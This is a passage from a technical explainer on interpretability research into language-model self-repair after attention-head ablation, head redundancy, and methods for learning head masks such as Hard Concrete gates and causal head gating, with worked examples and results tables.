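*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) reports that, on more varied text, the backup heads sometimes copy names even in the intact model. Part of the recovery comes from weaker suppression rather than from copying. Wang and colleagues found two heads that lower the logit of the correct name, and McDougall and colleagues later showed that one head in GPT-2 small suppresses whatever token the model is about to predict. When the name movers are masked, the model predicts the correct name less strongly, so the suppression weakens and the name's logit partly recovers.

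### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that require a fact, such as which sport the baseball player Honus Wagner played. They ablated whole attention layers, not single heads, and worked at the last position of the prompt:

1. Run the intact model and compute each layer's direct effect, which is how much its output adds to the logit of the model's top answer if everything else stays fixed.
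2. Replace one attention layer's output with its output on another prompt, and repeat this with 15 different prompts.
3. Record how far the top answer's logit falls. This is the total effect, which includes all the consequences for later layers.
4. Compute the direct effect of every later layer again in the ablated model.

"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" reports that, for most layers and prompts, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect. This was unexpected, since an ablation can also deprive later layers of something they need, which should make the total effect at least as large. It was smaller because later layers can compensate. In the paper's main example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer, while the other later attention layers hardly changed. The effect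 is named after the Hydra, the mythical monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off.

Later feed-forward layers also responded to the ablation. In the intact model, they lowered the top answer's logit, partly cancelling what the attention layers had added, an effect McGrath and colleagues call erasure. After the ablation, they lowered it less. This reduction in erasure made up a larger share of the response when the ablated layer was deeper in the model, and accounted for almost all of it after an ablation at layer 23 of 32.

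For ablations in the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Repair was incomplete on average at every layer after the thirteenth, so ablations still had effects, but these were much smaller than the direct effects.

### Self-repair on ordinary text

Both of those studies used narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads on general text. They start from the final residual stream $r$ at a position, which the model divides by a normalisation factor $S$ before it computes the logits. If $L$ is the vector that turns the result into the logit of the correct next token, a head with output $o_h$ has the direct effect

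$$\text{DE}_h = \frac{\langle o_h, L\rangle}{S}$$

If no later part of the model responded to the ablation, the logit would change by exactly as much as the direct effect does. Self-repair is the difference:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_h$$

Replacing a head's output with its output on unrelated text usually removes nearly all of the head's direct effect. Suppose that effect was to raise the logit by 0.5, but the logit falls by only 0.2 after the replacement. Self-repair is then 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so later parts of the model have made up 60% of the loss.

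The result is a net figure, because later components may also do worse when a head they relied on is missing. Rushing and Nanda call this breakage, and it makes the value negative for a helpful head. A value near zero could therefore mean that nothing happened downstream, or that repair and breakage cancelled out.

Many heads in Pythia-1B, an open language model, showed partial self-repair on a million tokens of text, as did many heads in other models, up to Llama-7B. Because a head typically has a large direct effect on only a few tokens, a separate analysis covered the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair there too.

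The amount of repair varied widely, even for a single head. On some tokens the repair was larger than the original direct effect, so the model gave the correct token a higher logit without the head. For head 14 in layer 20 of Pythia-410M, the size of the direct effect on a token barely predicted how much the logit would change. No simple correction, such as assuming that the model always recovers 70% of a late head's effect, fits these results.

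Incomplete repair distorts the ranking of heads less than it distorts their measured effects. If one head matters ten times as much as the next, it still ranks first after losing 70% of its measured effect. But differing amounts of repair can move heads near a cut-off to the wrong side of it. On a narrow task, repair can be complete, and then a head with a large direct effect would drop out of the ranking.

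Part of the repair came from a small number of neurons in the feed-forward layers. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1, and self-repair is 0.7. The last feed-forward layer of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, but a single neuron restored at least a tenth of one head's direct effect on more than 40% of the tokens where that effect was largest. The neurons responsible varied with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens.

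### How normalisation repairs a logit

Some of the repair needs no later head or neuron at all. Suppose the researcher ablates a head in the last layer, so that only the final normalisation and the conversion to logits follow. The ablation changes the head's output by $\Delta o$, the residual stream from $r$ to $r + \Delta o$, and the normalisation factor from $S$ to $S'$. The new logit is

$$\text{logit}' = \frac{\langle r + \Delta o,\, L\rangle}{S'} = \frac{S}{S'}\left(\frac{\langle r, L\rangle}{S} + \frac{\langle \Delta o, L\rangle}{S}\right) = \frac{S}{S'}\big(\text{logit} + \Delta\text{DE}_h\big)$$

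Subtracting the old logit gives the formula that Rushing and Nanda derive:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_h$$

The first term is the repair. If the residual stream gets shorter, the model divides by a smaller number and everything left in the stream counts for more. Take a scale ratio $S/S'$ of 1.02, a logit of 15 and a lost direct effect of 0.5:

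$$\Delta\text{logit} = 0.02 \times 15 + 1.02 \times (-0.5) = 0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$$

The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. A 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss because it applies to the whole logit, not just the part the head contributed.

Ablation tends to shorten the residual stream because a head's output is part of it. Write $r = q + o_h$, where $q$ is everything the other components added. Zeroing the head changes the squared length by

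$$\lVert q\rVert^2 - \lVert q + o_h\rVert^2 = -\lVert o_h\rVert^2 - 2\langle q, o_h\rangle$$

This is negative unless $q$ points fairly strongly against the head's output. When a head has a large direct effect, the other components are probably predicting the same token, so $q$ tends to point the same way as the head's output and the stream shrinks further. Resampling partly offsets the shrinkage by adding back a vector of similar length, although the new vector is less likely to point the same way as the rest of the stream.

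Rushing and Nanda ablated one last-layer head in Pythia-160M and measured the scale on the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. Resample ablation reduced the scale on 90.66% of these tokens, mean ablation on 98.75%, and zero ablation on all of them.

Zero ablation can raise the correct token's logit even when the head was supporting that token. If the stream becomes 5% shorter, the ratio is 1/0.95, or about 1.053. In the example above, removing the head's contribution would lower the logit from 15 to 14.5, but rescaling would then raise it to 14.5 × 1.053 ≈ 15.26. Rushing and Nanda found such increases for another head in the last layer of Pythia-160M. In that model, the attention and feed-forward parts of a layer run in parallel, so only the normalisation could have caused the increases.

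Rescaling stretches the gaps between all the tokens' logits, so a higher logit for the correct token does not always mean a better prediction. A ratio of 1.02 widens a 10-logit gap between the correct token and another to 10.2, whether the correct token is ahead or behind.

Averaged over many layers and models, normalisation made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda treat this as a rough indication. They computed the share separately for each token and, because the raw ratios were often extreme, counted values below 0% as 0% and values above 100% as 100%. The figure is a share of the direct effect, although their paper sometimes describes it as a share of the total repair. Freezing the normalisation factor removes this kind of repair.

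### Does a backup switch on?

In the neuron example, the neuron subtracts 0.7 in the intact model and stops when the head is removed, so nothing new has switched on. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair in general works this way. In their account, later components are always offsetting the output of earlier ones, and an ablation only removes the output they were offsetting.

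An ordinary ablation compares only two states, so it cannot distinguish a counterweight from a backup that switches on. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the signal gradually. Four language models judged whether statements were true or false, and in each model one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers set these neurons to values between their normal level ($\lambda = 1$) and their level on a matched statement with the opposite answer ($\lambda = -1$). At $\lambda = 0$, the neurons carried no information about the answer. They then measured how much a later component $k$ contributed to the correct verdict, and fitted the line

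$$E_k(\lambda) = \text{own}_k + \gamma_k \lambda$$

The constant $\text{own}_k$ is what the component contributes regardless of the signal, and a component with a negative slope $\gamma_k$ is a counterweight. If $\text{own}_k$ is 0 and $\gamma_k$ is −0.7, the component subtracts 0.7 in the intact model and contributes nothing when the signal is removed. If the signal is reversed, the component adds 0.7, because it opposes a signal that now favors the wrong answer. The choice of replacement value can therefore change how much repair a researcher measures.

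Ahmad and colleagues found that components' contributions changed roughly linearly with the signal, whereas the contribution of a backup that switches on should stay flat until the signal falls below some level and then rise. Of the 81 components they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three signal levels also predicted the contributions at two levels in between fairly well, with $R^2$ from 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. In the indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed the pattern, all seven as counterweights.

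This is good evidence that a standing response explains many cases, but weaker evidence that it explains all of them. The researchers chose the 81 components because their weights raise or lower words for truth or falsity, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. They also acknowledge that other smooth curves could fit the few levels they tested. In their audit, normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response, which seems to conflict with the 30% above. But they altered one or two neurons, which probably changes the length of the residual stream less than removing a head, and they measured gaps between answers instead of a single logit.

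*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found signs of both mechanisms in Pythia-410M. As the researchers removed ten retrieval heads one by one, copy suppression fell almost to zero, as expected under the counterweight account, and the net contribution of the backup heads grew. To find out what the backup heads were responding to, the researchers left the retrieval heads on but removed the retrieval heads' direct contribution from the inputs of selected backup heads. Those backup heads contributed about the same as before or slightly less, so losing that direct input is not enough to produce the backup response. The backup heads could still be responding proportionally through some longer route.

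The meaning of an ablation effect depends on which account is right. If a head adds 1 and a counterweight subtracts 0.7 in response, the head's net influence in the intact model is 0.3. The ablation measures this correctly, while the direct effect of 1 overstates it. If instead a backup adds 0.7 only after the head is removed, the head contributed the full 1 in the intact model, and the ablation effect of 0.3 understates its role.

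### Masking several heads together

Recent experiments on groups of heads show how much masking one head at a time can miss. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, tested how well six models copy from earlier text. Each prompt was a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. A model can predict only the second block, by copying the first, so the drop in average loss from the first block to the second measures how much copying helps. In GPT-2 small, the loss fell from 12.61 to 0.21 nats, a copying gain of 12.40.

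Heads that attend to the token to be copied are known as induction heads. In each model, Wang picked the five that did this most strongly and replaced their outputs with averages. He did the same for a larger group that contained most or all of the five. He had found the larger groups from the weights alone, by checking which heads write in directions that other heads read.

| Model | Heads in group | Five induction heads | Group without them | Whole group |
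|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 | 60.8% | 72.9% | 94.7% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 | 4.7% | 75.4% | 93.4% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 | 3.6% | 102.0% | 108.5% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 | 63.7% | 100.5% | 101.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 25 | 60.0% | 92.1% | 86.2% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 | 41.3% | 96.9% | 97.1% |

Each percentage is the share of the copying gain destroyed. A value over 100% means the model predicted the repeat worse than the first block. Masking the five heads with the clearest copying pattern destroyed from 3.6% to 63.7% of the gain. Someone who masked only those five in GPT-2 medium or large would have concluded that they hardly matter.

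Masking random groups of the same size, drawn from the same layers, removed only 2.9% of the gain in GPT-2 small and 2.0% in GPT-2 medium. The GPT-Neo result is much less informative because masking random groups removed 97.1% of the gain. In Pythia-2.8B, the group is so large that a control from the same layers has to include many of the same heads. Masking a control drawn only from heads outside the group removed 2.9%.

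GPT-2 small shows both patterns from the two-head example. Removing one head, which marks each token with the token before it, destroyed 1.9% of the gain. Removing 24 other heads, none of them among the five induction heads, destroyed 13.5%. Removing all 25 destroyed 72.9%, far more than the sum of 15.4%, so each part can make up for much of the loss of the other. The five induction heads and those 25 show the opposite pattern. Their separate effects sum to 133.7%, but removing all 30 destroyed 94.7%. This would make sense if copying needs both sets, although some overlap was inevitable because removing heads can hardly destroy much more than 100% of the gain.

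These totals do not show whether the remaining heads changed after the ablation or were already copying before it. Rushing and Nanda mention informally observing that induction heads don't seem to be self-repaired. If that also holds in the larger GPT-2 models, redundancy that existed before the ablation is the more likely explanation.

#### When no single head changes the answer

In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) studied models that take both images and text. For example, they showed a model a picture of a blue strawberry and asked what colour a strawberry usually is. They kept only the cases where the intact model correctly answered "red", then zeroed heads at the last position and counted how often the answer flipped to "blue".

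In Qwen-VL 7B, zeroing a group of 21 heads flipped 68.4% of the answers, but zeroing the most influential single head flipped only 9.4%. Of the answers that the group flipped, 85.5% did not flip when heads were zeroed one at a time. The effect was much less spread out across heads in PaliGemma 3B. Zeroing its group of eight heads flipped 95.9% of the answers, zeroing one head alone flipped 58.7%, and only 35.3% of the group's flips required zeroing more than one head.

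Lietzow and colleagues describe this as compensation and redundancy, but it could also happen if the heads' contributions simply add up. If "red" leads by 5 logits and each of ten heads contributes 0.8 of that lead, removing any one head doesn't change the answer, while removing all ten puts "red" 3 logits behind. Their measurements fit this explanation, since removing individual heads reduced the lead by 0.2 to 1.7 points even where the answer stayed the same. Showing compensation or redundancy would require finding that removing the group reduces the lead by more than the sum of the individual reductions.

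The way researchers choose a group can also produce such a result. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) searched for sets of heads whose removal raises the probability of a target class above 0.5. The search added a second head only when no single head was enough, which guaranteed that no head in the 50 sets of two or more would reach the target alone. The more informative figure is that 50 of the 54 sets needed more than one head.

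The study also restored the removed heads one at a time. The models answered a median of 4 of 15 test questions correctly with the whole set removed, 5.5 with the best single head restored, and 8 with all the heads restored. If any one head in a set had been enough, restoring it should have repaired nearly all the damage.

### Why training leaves spare heads

A model never loses a head in normal use, so the ability to work without one looks like wasted capacity. According to McGrath and colleagues, the discoverers of the backup heads suggested an early explanation: dropout during training favors models that can do without any particular part. But Chinchilla was trained without dropout and still showed the Hydra effect, so dropout is not necessary for self-repair, though it may add to it in models that use it. McGrath and colleagues conjecture, without testing the idea, that training updates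 may sometimes break a component by accident, which would also favor robust models.

Rushing and Nanda favour an explanation they call iterative inference, in which the residual stream holds a draft of the answer and each layer reduces whatever error remains. Several heads can make the same correction, and the first to make it also adds a signal that it has been made. If a researcher removes that head, the error remains and a later head corrects it. Self-repair would then be a side effect of how the model normally works.

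Some evidence supports this. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup name movers the residual stream that the name movers normally receive, the backups copied the name. They also found that adding a head's own output to its input makes some heads contribute less, as one would expect if that output signals that the job is done. But not all heads do this, and some tasks seem to depend on a chain of different heads that cannot replace each other.

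Theories of training also suggest why several heads might do the same thing even before any head is masked. Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, analysed a simplified attention layer that has to find the one token in a sequence that carries a signal. The signal is a mixture of several hidden directions. Early in training, all the heads align with the average signal and so learn much the same thing. They move apart only later, when they pick up the other directions, and some heads remain redundant.

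In this model, redundant heads do some harm. The softmax makes each head's attention weights add up to one, so a head with no useful tokens to attend to still adds an average of noisy ones. An alternative rule that lets heads contribute nothing on a given input gives better predictions. Masking a redundant head might therefore help slightly, which would fit the small gains in BLEU that some removals produced in Michel and colleagues' translation model. But the comparison is loose, because the simplified layer averages its heads equally, while a real transformer can learn to shrink a useless head's output.

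Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, sees more value in extra heads. He asks how many relations between tokens one attention layer can store, where a relation means that one token should attend to another. When the vectors have far fewer dimensions than there are tokens, different relations interfere with each other. Splitting the same total number of key dimensions among more heads reduces this interference, even if each token only needs to attend to one other. A model may then have more capacity than its relations require, in which case many heads could be removed.

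Adler also suggests that several heads may store the same important relation because this reduces noise. If ten heads carry the same signal with independent noise, their average has about a third of the noise of one head. Removing one of the ten increases the noise by only about 5%, so each head would look dispensable when masked alone, even though the duplication is useful. Adler's proofs and experiments concern single layers, and he did not test his interpretation that this duplication is linked to removable heads in large models.

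Redundancy can also disappear during training. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) followed two heads in the tiny Pythia-14M model that attend to the word that settles an ambiguous word's meaning. After 2,000 training steps, masking both heads damaged the layer's representations much more than masking either alone. By the end of training, masking just one did nearly as much damage as masking both. This fits the idea that heads start out alike and specialise later, but Michel and colleagues saw the reverse in their translation model, where more heads became dispensable as training continued.

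## Learning which heads to mask

Masking heads one at a time, or in the order of a score, leaves most combinations untested. GPT-2 small's 144 mask variables have about 2 × 10⁴³ possible settings. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, and even a brute-force search for the five that do the most damage when masked together would have to compare 9.3 trillion groups. Researchers can instead treat the mask variables as parameters and learn them all together by gradient descent, as a model learns its weights.

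The researcher adds a gate to every head and uses gradient descent to train the gates to minimize the task loss plus a penalty for each open gate. Gradient descent changes values in small steps, so each gate can take any value between 0 and 1 instead of being limited to 0 or 1.

The obvious penalty is the sum of the gate values, but shrinking a gate to 0.3 lowers this sum without switching the head off. If the model's weights are also training, a gate can even fall to 0.01 while the head's block of the output projection grows a hundredfold, so the penalty almost disappears and the head's output stays the same. Penalising the number of nonzero gates, called the $L_0$ norm, would be better because a gate at 0.3 then adds as much to the penalty as a gate at 1. But this count is flat except for a jump at zero, so it has no useful slope for training.

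### The Hard Concrete gate

Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, solved this by making the gates random. Each gate has a learned parameter, $\log\alpha$, and takes a new random value for every batch of training data. The gate can be exactly zero, yet the probability that it is zero changes smoothly with $\log\alpha$. They used such gates to remove neurons and image filters, but the method is the same for heads:

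1. Sample a number $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1, and turn it into a value $s$ that tends to lie near 0 or 1:
$$s = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log u - \log(1-u) + \log\alpha}{\beta}\right)$$
2. Stretch $s$ from the interval (0, 1) to a slightly wider one, $(\gamma, \zeta)$:
$$\bar{s} = s(\zeta-\gamma)+\gamma$$
3. Clip the result, so that anything below 0 becomes 0 and anything above 1 becomes 1:
$$z = \min(1, \max(0, \bar{s}))$$
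4. Penalise the probability that the gate is not zero:
$$P(z \neq 0) = \sigma\!\left(\log\alpha - \beta\log\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, and the temperature $\beta$ controls how strongly the values crowd towards the two ends. Louizos and colleagues set $\beta = 2/3$, $\gamma = -0.1$ and $\zeta = 1.1$. With $\log\alpha = 0$, four possible draws give these gates:

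| $u$ | $s$ | Stretched | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.036 | −0.057 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.219 | 0.163 | 0.163 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.9 | 0.964 | 1.057 | 1 |

Without the stretch, $s$ would come close to 0 but never reach it, and no head would ever be fully off. The probability of a nonzero gate is

$$P(z\neq 0) = \sigma\!\left(0 - \tfrac{2}{3}\log\tfrac{0.1}{1.1}\right) = \sigma(1.60) = 0.83$$

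so the gate is exactly 0 in 17% of draws. By symmetry it is exactly 1 in another 17%, and somewhere in between in the other 66%. If training lowers $\log\alpha$ to −3, the probability of a nonzero gate falls to 0.20.

The full training objective is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\sum_h P(z_h\neq 0)$$

where $\lambda$ is roughly the price of keeping a head, in units of loss. The randomness doesn't block the gradient, because once $u$ has been drawn, the gate is an ordinary function of $\log\alpha$. Draws that end up clipped add nothing to the gradient of the task loss, but the penalty always has a slope. After training, the researcher drops the noise and computes each gate from $\sigma(\log\alpha)$ with the same stretch and clip. With these settings, a head is off if its $\log\alpha$ is below −2.40.

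### Straight-through gates and fixed numbers of heads

A simpler method runs the model with masks of exactly 0 or 1 and approximates the gradient. Each head has a learned number $a_h$, and its gate is 1 if $\sigma(a_h) > 0.5$ and 0 otherwise. The derivative of this step is zero almost everywhere, so the straight-through estimator uses the slope of $\sigma(a_h)$ instead. If $a_h = 0.2$, for example, the head is fully on, but the gradient is computed with a slope of about 0.25. When the gradient points towards closing the gate, training lowers $a_h$, and the head switches off once $a_h$ reaches zero.

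The advantage is that training only uses masks that the researcher could apply afterwards. But as Louizos and colleagues point out, the gradient is biased, because it is computed from a different function than the one the model ran. Some versions add random noise to $a_h$ before the threshold, so that borderline heads are sometimes on and sometimes off during training. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this version, called a Gumbel-sigmoid gate, to look for heads that make a model assign higher probability to whatever appears in its context.

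With either kind of gate, $\lambda$ controls the number of heads only indirectly. Li and colleagues found $\lambda$ hard to tune for Hard Concrete gates in BERT. Raising it from 0.0009 to 0.0014 cut the number of remaining heads from 30 to 11, and no value, however small, kept more than 117 of the 144. Their own method keeps exactly $K$ heads. It gives each head a learned score, adds random noise and picks the $K$ highest. A chain of softmax functions replaces the hard choices so that gradients can pass through. A straight-through version, which makes the hard choices but ignores them when computing the gradient, did about as well unless fewer than a sixth of the heads remained.

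One can also learn the gates without fixing how many heads to mask, then rank the heads by their learned values. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) masks the top 80 heads in such a ranking. It chose that number on held-out data, as a compromise between resisting misleading contexts and doing little harm on ordinary prompts.

### Thirty-eight of 48 encoder heads

In 2019, the year of Michel and colleagues' experiments, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, applied Hard Concrete gates to a model that translates English into Russian. Its encoder has six layers of eight heads. Before removing any, they looked for heads with a recognisable function and found three kinds:

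- Positional heads give their largest attention weight to the same neighbouring position at least 90% of the time.
- Syntactic heads link words in a particular grammatical relation, such as a verb and its object, clearly more often than a guess based on typical distance would.
- One head in the first layer attends to the rarest words in the sentence.

They then added the gates to the trained model and continued training. On news translation, removing 38 of the encoder's 48 heads lowered BLEU by only 0.15. On film subtitles, which are shorter and simpler, removing 44 lowered it by 0.25. Specialised heads were removed last. With 17 heads left in the subtitle model, the encoder still had heads for every function on the list.

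However, Voita and colleagues trained the encoder's weights along with the gates. They froze the decoder so that it couldn't take over the functions of lost encoder heads, but some functions still moved within the encoder. As the number of heads fell, positional heads began to track grammatical relations as well. The result therefore doesn't show that the original encoder relied on only ten of its heads.

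In *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization*, Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2019) ran both kinds of experiment on a model that summarises news articles. With the weights frozen, they masked heads one at a time. Apart from a head trained specifically to copy words from the article, no head made a significant difference to ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with a human one. With gates and further training, they removed 34 of 64 heads, and ROUGE-1 fell only from 38.76 to 38.67. All the heads that attend to neighbouring positions survived, making up almost half of the remaining heads. Redundancy would explain why masking any one of these heads had made no significant difference.

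### Use, adaptation and training without the head

Whether a model "needs" a head can mean at least three things, and they call for different experiments.

| Question | What the researcher trains |
|---|---|
| Does the trained model use the head? | Nothing, or only the gates |
| Can the model adapt to losing the head? | The trained model's weights, with the head removed or its gate closing |
| Could the model have been trained without the head? | A new model that never had the head |

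The 0.15 BLEU result resolves the question about adaptation. To test training without the heads, Voita and colleagues also put gates on all 144 heads of the translation model, including those in the decoder, and pruned it to several sizes. For each size, they trained a new model from random weights, with as many heads in each layer as the pruned model had.

| Heads left | BLEU, pruned from the trained model | BLEU, trained from scratch |
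|---|---|---|
| 144 | 29.6 | 29.6 |
| 75 | 29.62 | 29.47 |
| 58 | 29.36 | 28.95 |
| 36 | 29.06 | 28.56 |
| 26 | 28.90 | 28.41 |

With 26 heads, the pruned model scores 0.7 points below the full model, and the model trained from scratch scores 1.2 points below it. Some heads therefore seem to help a model learn even if the finished model can adapt to losing them. But the differences are fairly small, and even the smallest model trained from scratch translates reasonably well.

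Li and colleagues compared freezing BERT's weights with training them alongside the mask, on the sentence-pair task. With frozen weights and 24 of 144 heads left, accuracy was above 70% when they learned which heads to keep, but below 50% when they used the gradient score. Relying on the gradient score would therefore overestimate how many heads the trained model needed. When the weights were trained with the mask, BERT lost 5.5 percentage points with only 12 heads left. This joint training did better than frozen weights at almost every number of heads.

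### Causal head gating

*Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) learns gates for large language models with all the weights frozen. Each gate is a number between 0 and 1, used without sampling. Because the method learns only one parameter per head, fitting takes minutes even for models with billions of parameters. It requires only texts that show the task done correctly, without matched prompts or labels.

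With frozen weights, gradient descent opens the gates of heads that help predict these texts and closes the gates of heads that get in the way. A head that makes no difference is a problem, because its gate has no reason to move. If that gate ends near 1, it looks just like the gate of a head that the task needs. Nam and colleagues therefore add a small push:

$$\mathcal{L}(G) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x;\, G) \;-\; \lambda\sum_{h}\sigma^{-1}(G_h)$$

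The first term is the usual loss on the correct text $y$ after prompt $x$. The second pushes the gates open when $\lambda$ is positive and closed when it is negative. In it, $\sigma^{-1}$ is the inverse of the sigmoid, which they clip to keep the push weak compared with the task loss. They first fit the gates with $\lambda = 0$, then fit them twice more from that starting point, once with a positive $\lambda$ to get $G^+$ and once with a negative $\lambda$ to get $G^-$. The gates of irrelevant heads follow the push both times, while those of heads that matter resist it.

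The two fits give each head a score for each of three roles. The last two columns show made-up gate values for a typical head in each role and the resulting score.

| Role | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Score | Example gates ($G^+$, $G^-$) | Score in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High | $G^-$ | 0.98, 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Interfering | Low | Low | $1-G^+$ | 0.05, 0.02 | 0.95 |
| Irrelevant | High | Low | $G^+ \times (1-G^-)$ | 0.97, 0.04 | 0.93 |

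Facilitating heads stay on and interfering heads stay off, whether the penalty favours keeping heads on or switching them off.

#### Results on Llama 3

Nam and colleagues applied the method to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using tasks that tested mathematical reasoning, syntax and common sense. They repeated every fit with ten random seeds.

To test the scores, they started from the gates in $G^+$ and switched heads fully on and off in order of each score. Switching off facilitating heads lowered the log-probability of the correct text, switching off interfering heads raised it, and switching off irrelevant heads hardly changed it. This confirms that the labels describe what the heads do in that setting. But the other heads had the same gate values as when the labels were made, so the test doesn't show that the labels hold in the intact model.

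With a score cutoff of 0.5, 63.0% of heads were irrelevant to the syntax task and 64.6% to the commonsense task, and about a quarter were facilitating in each. For mathematics, 52.6% were facilitating and 39.0% irrelevant. The proportions were very similar in all four models. Mathematics probably uses more heads because the texts include worked solutions, which combine English, arithmetic and mathematical notation.

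The proportions were stable, but the heads that made them up varied from fit to fit. The next table gives the share of heads in Llama-3.1-8B that scored at least 0.5 in all ten fits, and the share that did so in at least one.

| Task | Facilitating, all fits | Facilitating, any fit | Interfering, all fits | Interfering, any fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 1.4% | 68.5% | 0.0% | 59.2% |
| Commonsense | 18.7% | 60.3% | 0.6% | 22.2% |
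| Mathematics | 25.3% | 75.0% | 1.0% | 21.2% |

On the syntax task, more than two-thirds of the heads were facilitating in at least one fit, but hardly any were facilitating in every fit. Across all models and tasks, 84.0% of heads were facilitating or interfering in at least one fit.

Redundant heads would produce this pattern. Suppose either head A or head B is enough for a task. When the penalty pushes gates closed, the fit can close one of the two but not both, and which one stays open is random. The open head is labelled facilitating and the closed one irrelevant, so the labels may swap with another seed. If the task needed both heads, both would be facilitating in every fit. The larger share of consistent heads in mathematics therefore suggests that more of the heads used for mathematics have no substitute.

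Nam and colleagues similarly conclude that each model contains several overlapping sets of heads that are enough for the task, and that a head's role depends on which others are active. Some of the variation could also come from fits that ended in poor solutions, but in either case a single fit is not enough to label a head. The "any" figures can only rise with more seeds, so they probably overstate how many heads take part.

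#### Agreement with patching

Nam and colleagues checked their scores against causal mediation analysis, an older method that copies a head's output on one prompt into the model's run on another. For example, a prompt lists ten words with their antonyms, followed by another word whose antonym the model must supply. Shuffling the antonyms in the list breaks the pattern. If copying one head's output on the intact prompt into the run on the shuffled prompt restores the right answer, that head carries information about the task.

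They used six tasks of this kind and two that involved continuing an abstract pattern such as ABA, all with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Because labels change between fits, they ran 10 or 20 fits per task and took each head's highest facilitation score. Heads that stood out in patching had much higher facilitation scores than the other heads in both groups of tasks ($p < 10^{-8}$ and $p < 10^{-15}$).

Heads that patching picks out tend to score high under gating, but so do many other heads. Nam and colleagues attribute this to gating finding more of the relevant heads and patching making fewer false identifications. That is plausible, because patching detects only heads that carry the one difference between the two prompts, while gating also keeps heads that, for example, help the model produce English words. But without an independent list of the relevant heads, one can't tell how many of the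 extra ones are mistakes.

#### Separating two ways of giving a task

A mask for the antonym task includes heads for working out that the task is antonyms as well as heads for producing them. To separate these, Nam and colleagues trained a single mask to do well on one version of a task and badly on another:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}$$

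In one version, the model has to infer the task from ten examples. In the other, it gets a written instruction and a single example. The mask was fitted on five tasks and tested on the sixth. When it was trained to remove the model's ability to learn from examples, accuracy on the sixth task fell to zero in the ten-example version, but in most cases stayed well above zero in the instruction version.

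The masks separated instructions from examples more cleanly on some tasks than on others. With "singular to plural" held out, a mask trained to forget instructions cut accuracy with instructions from 98% to 0%, but accuracy with examples only fell from 98% to 92%. A mask trained to forget examples cut accuracy with examples from 98% to 0%, but it also cut accuracy with instructions from 98% to 21%. Performance held up on three of the six tasks when the mask retained instructions and on four when it retained examples.

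The second term rewards any mask that makes the model fail at the unwanted version, including one that leaves on heads that disrupt it and removes the heads that normally counteract them. A drop to zero therefore doesn't prove that the mask removed the heads that normally read the examples. The successes on held-out tasks are better evidence, because they show that the model can handle one format without heads it needs for the other.

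### Many masks for one task

Masks from different seeds may disagree but still share a core. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for such a core in GPT-2. They put straight-through gates on edges instead of heads. An edge connects one component to a later one, and the model has about 32,500 of them. Switching off an edge hides the earlier component's output only from that later component.

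Two masks were trained on the indirect-object task, the second with an added penalty for reusing edges from the first. With either mask applied and everything outside it set to zero, the model chose the right name every time. One mask kept 1,158 edges and the other 1,289, but they shared only 96, or 4.1% of all the edges in either. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46.

Training produced different masks even without the penalty. Chen and colleagues also trained 20 masks that differed only in their random starting points. With these masks, the network kept 987 edges on average and was right 99.95% of the time, but only 20 edges appeared in every mask. They argue that backup heads that take over after an ablation can't easily explain this, because the alternative routes seem to exist side by side.

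Masks over whole heads have less room to vary than masks over edges, and choosing between two names is an easy test to pass. Learned head masks can also overlap substantially. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) trained two masks, gate-on and gate-off, of exactly 32 heads each in Llama-3.1-8B. They shared 16 heads, whereas two random sets of 32 would share one on average. Both masks may be concentrated in the same layers, which would raise the overlap expected by chance, but probably not to half. How much masks vary therefore depends on the task and the method, and measuring it requires training several.

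### Heads that WikiText does not need

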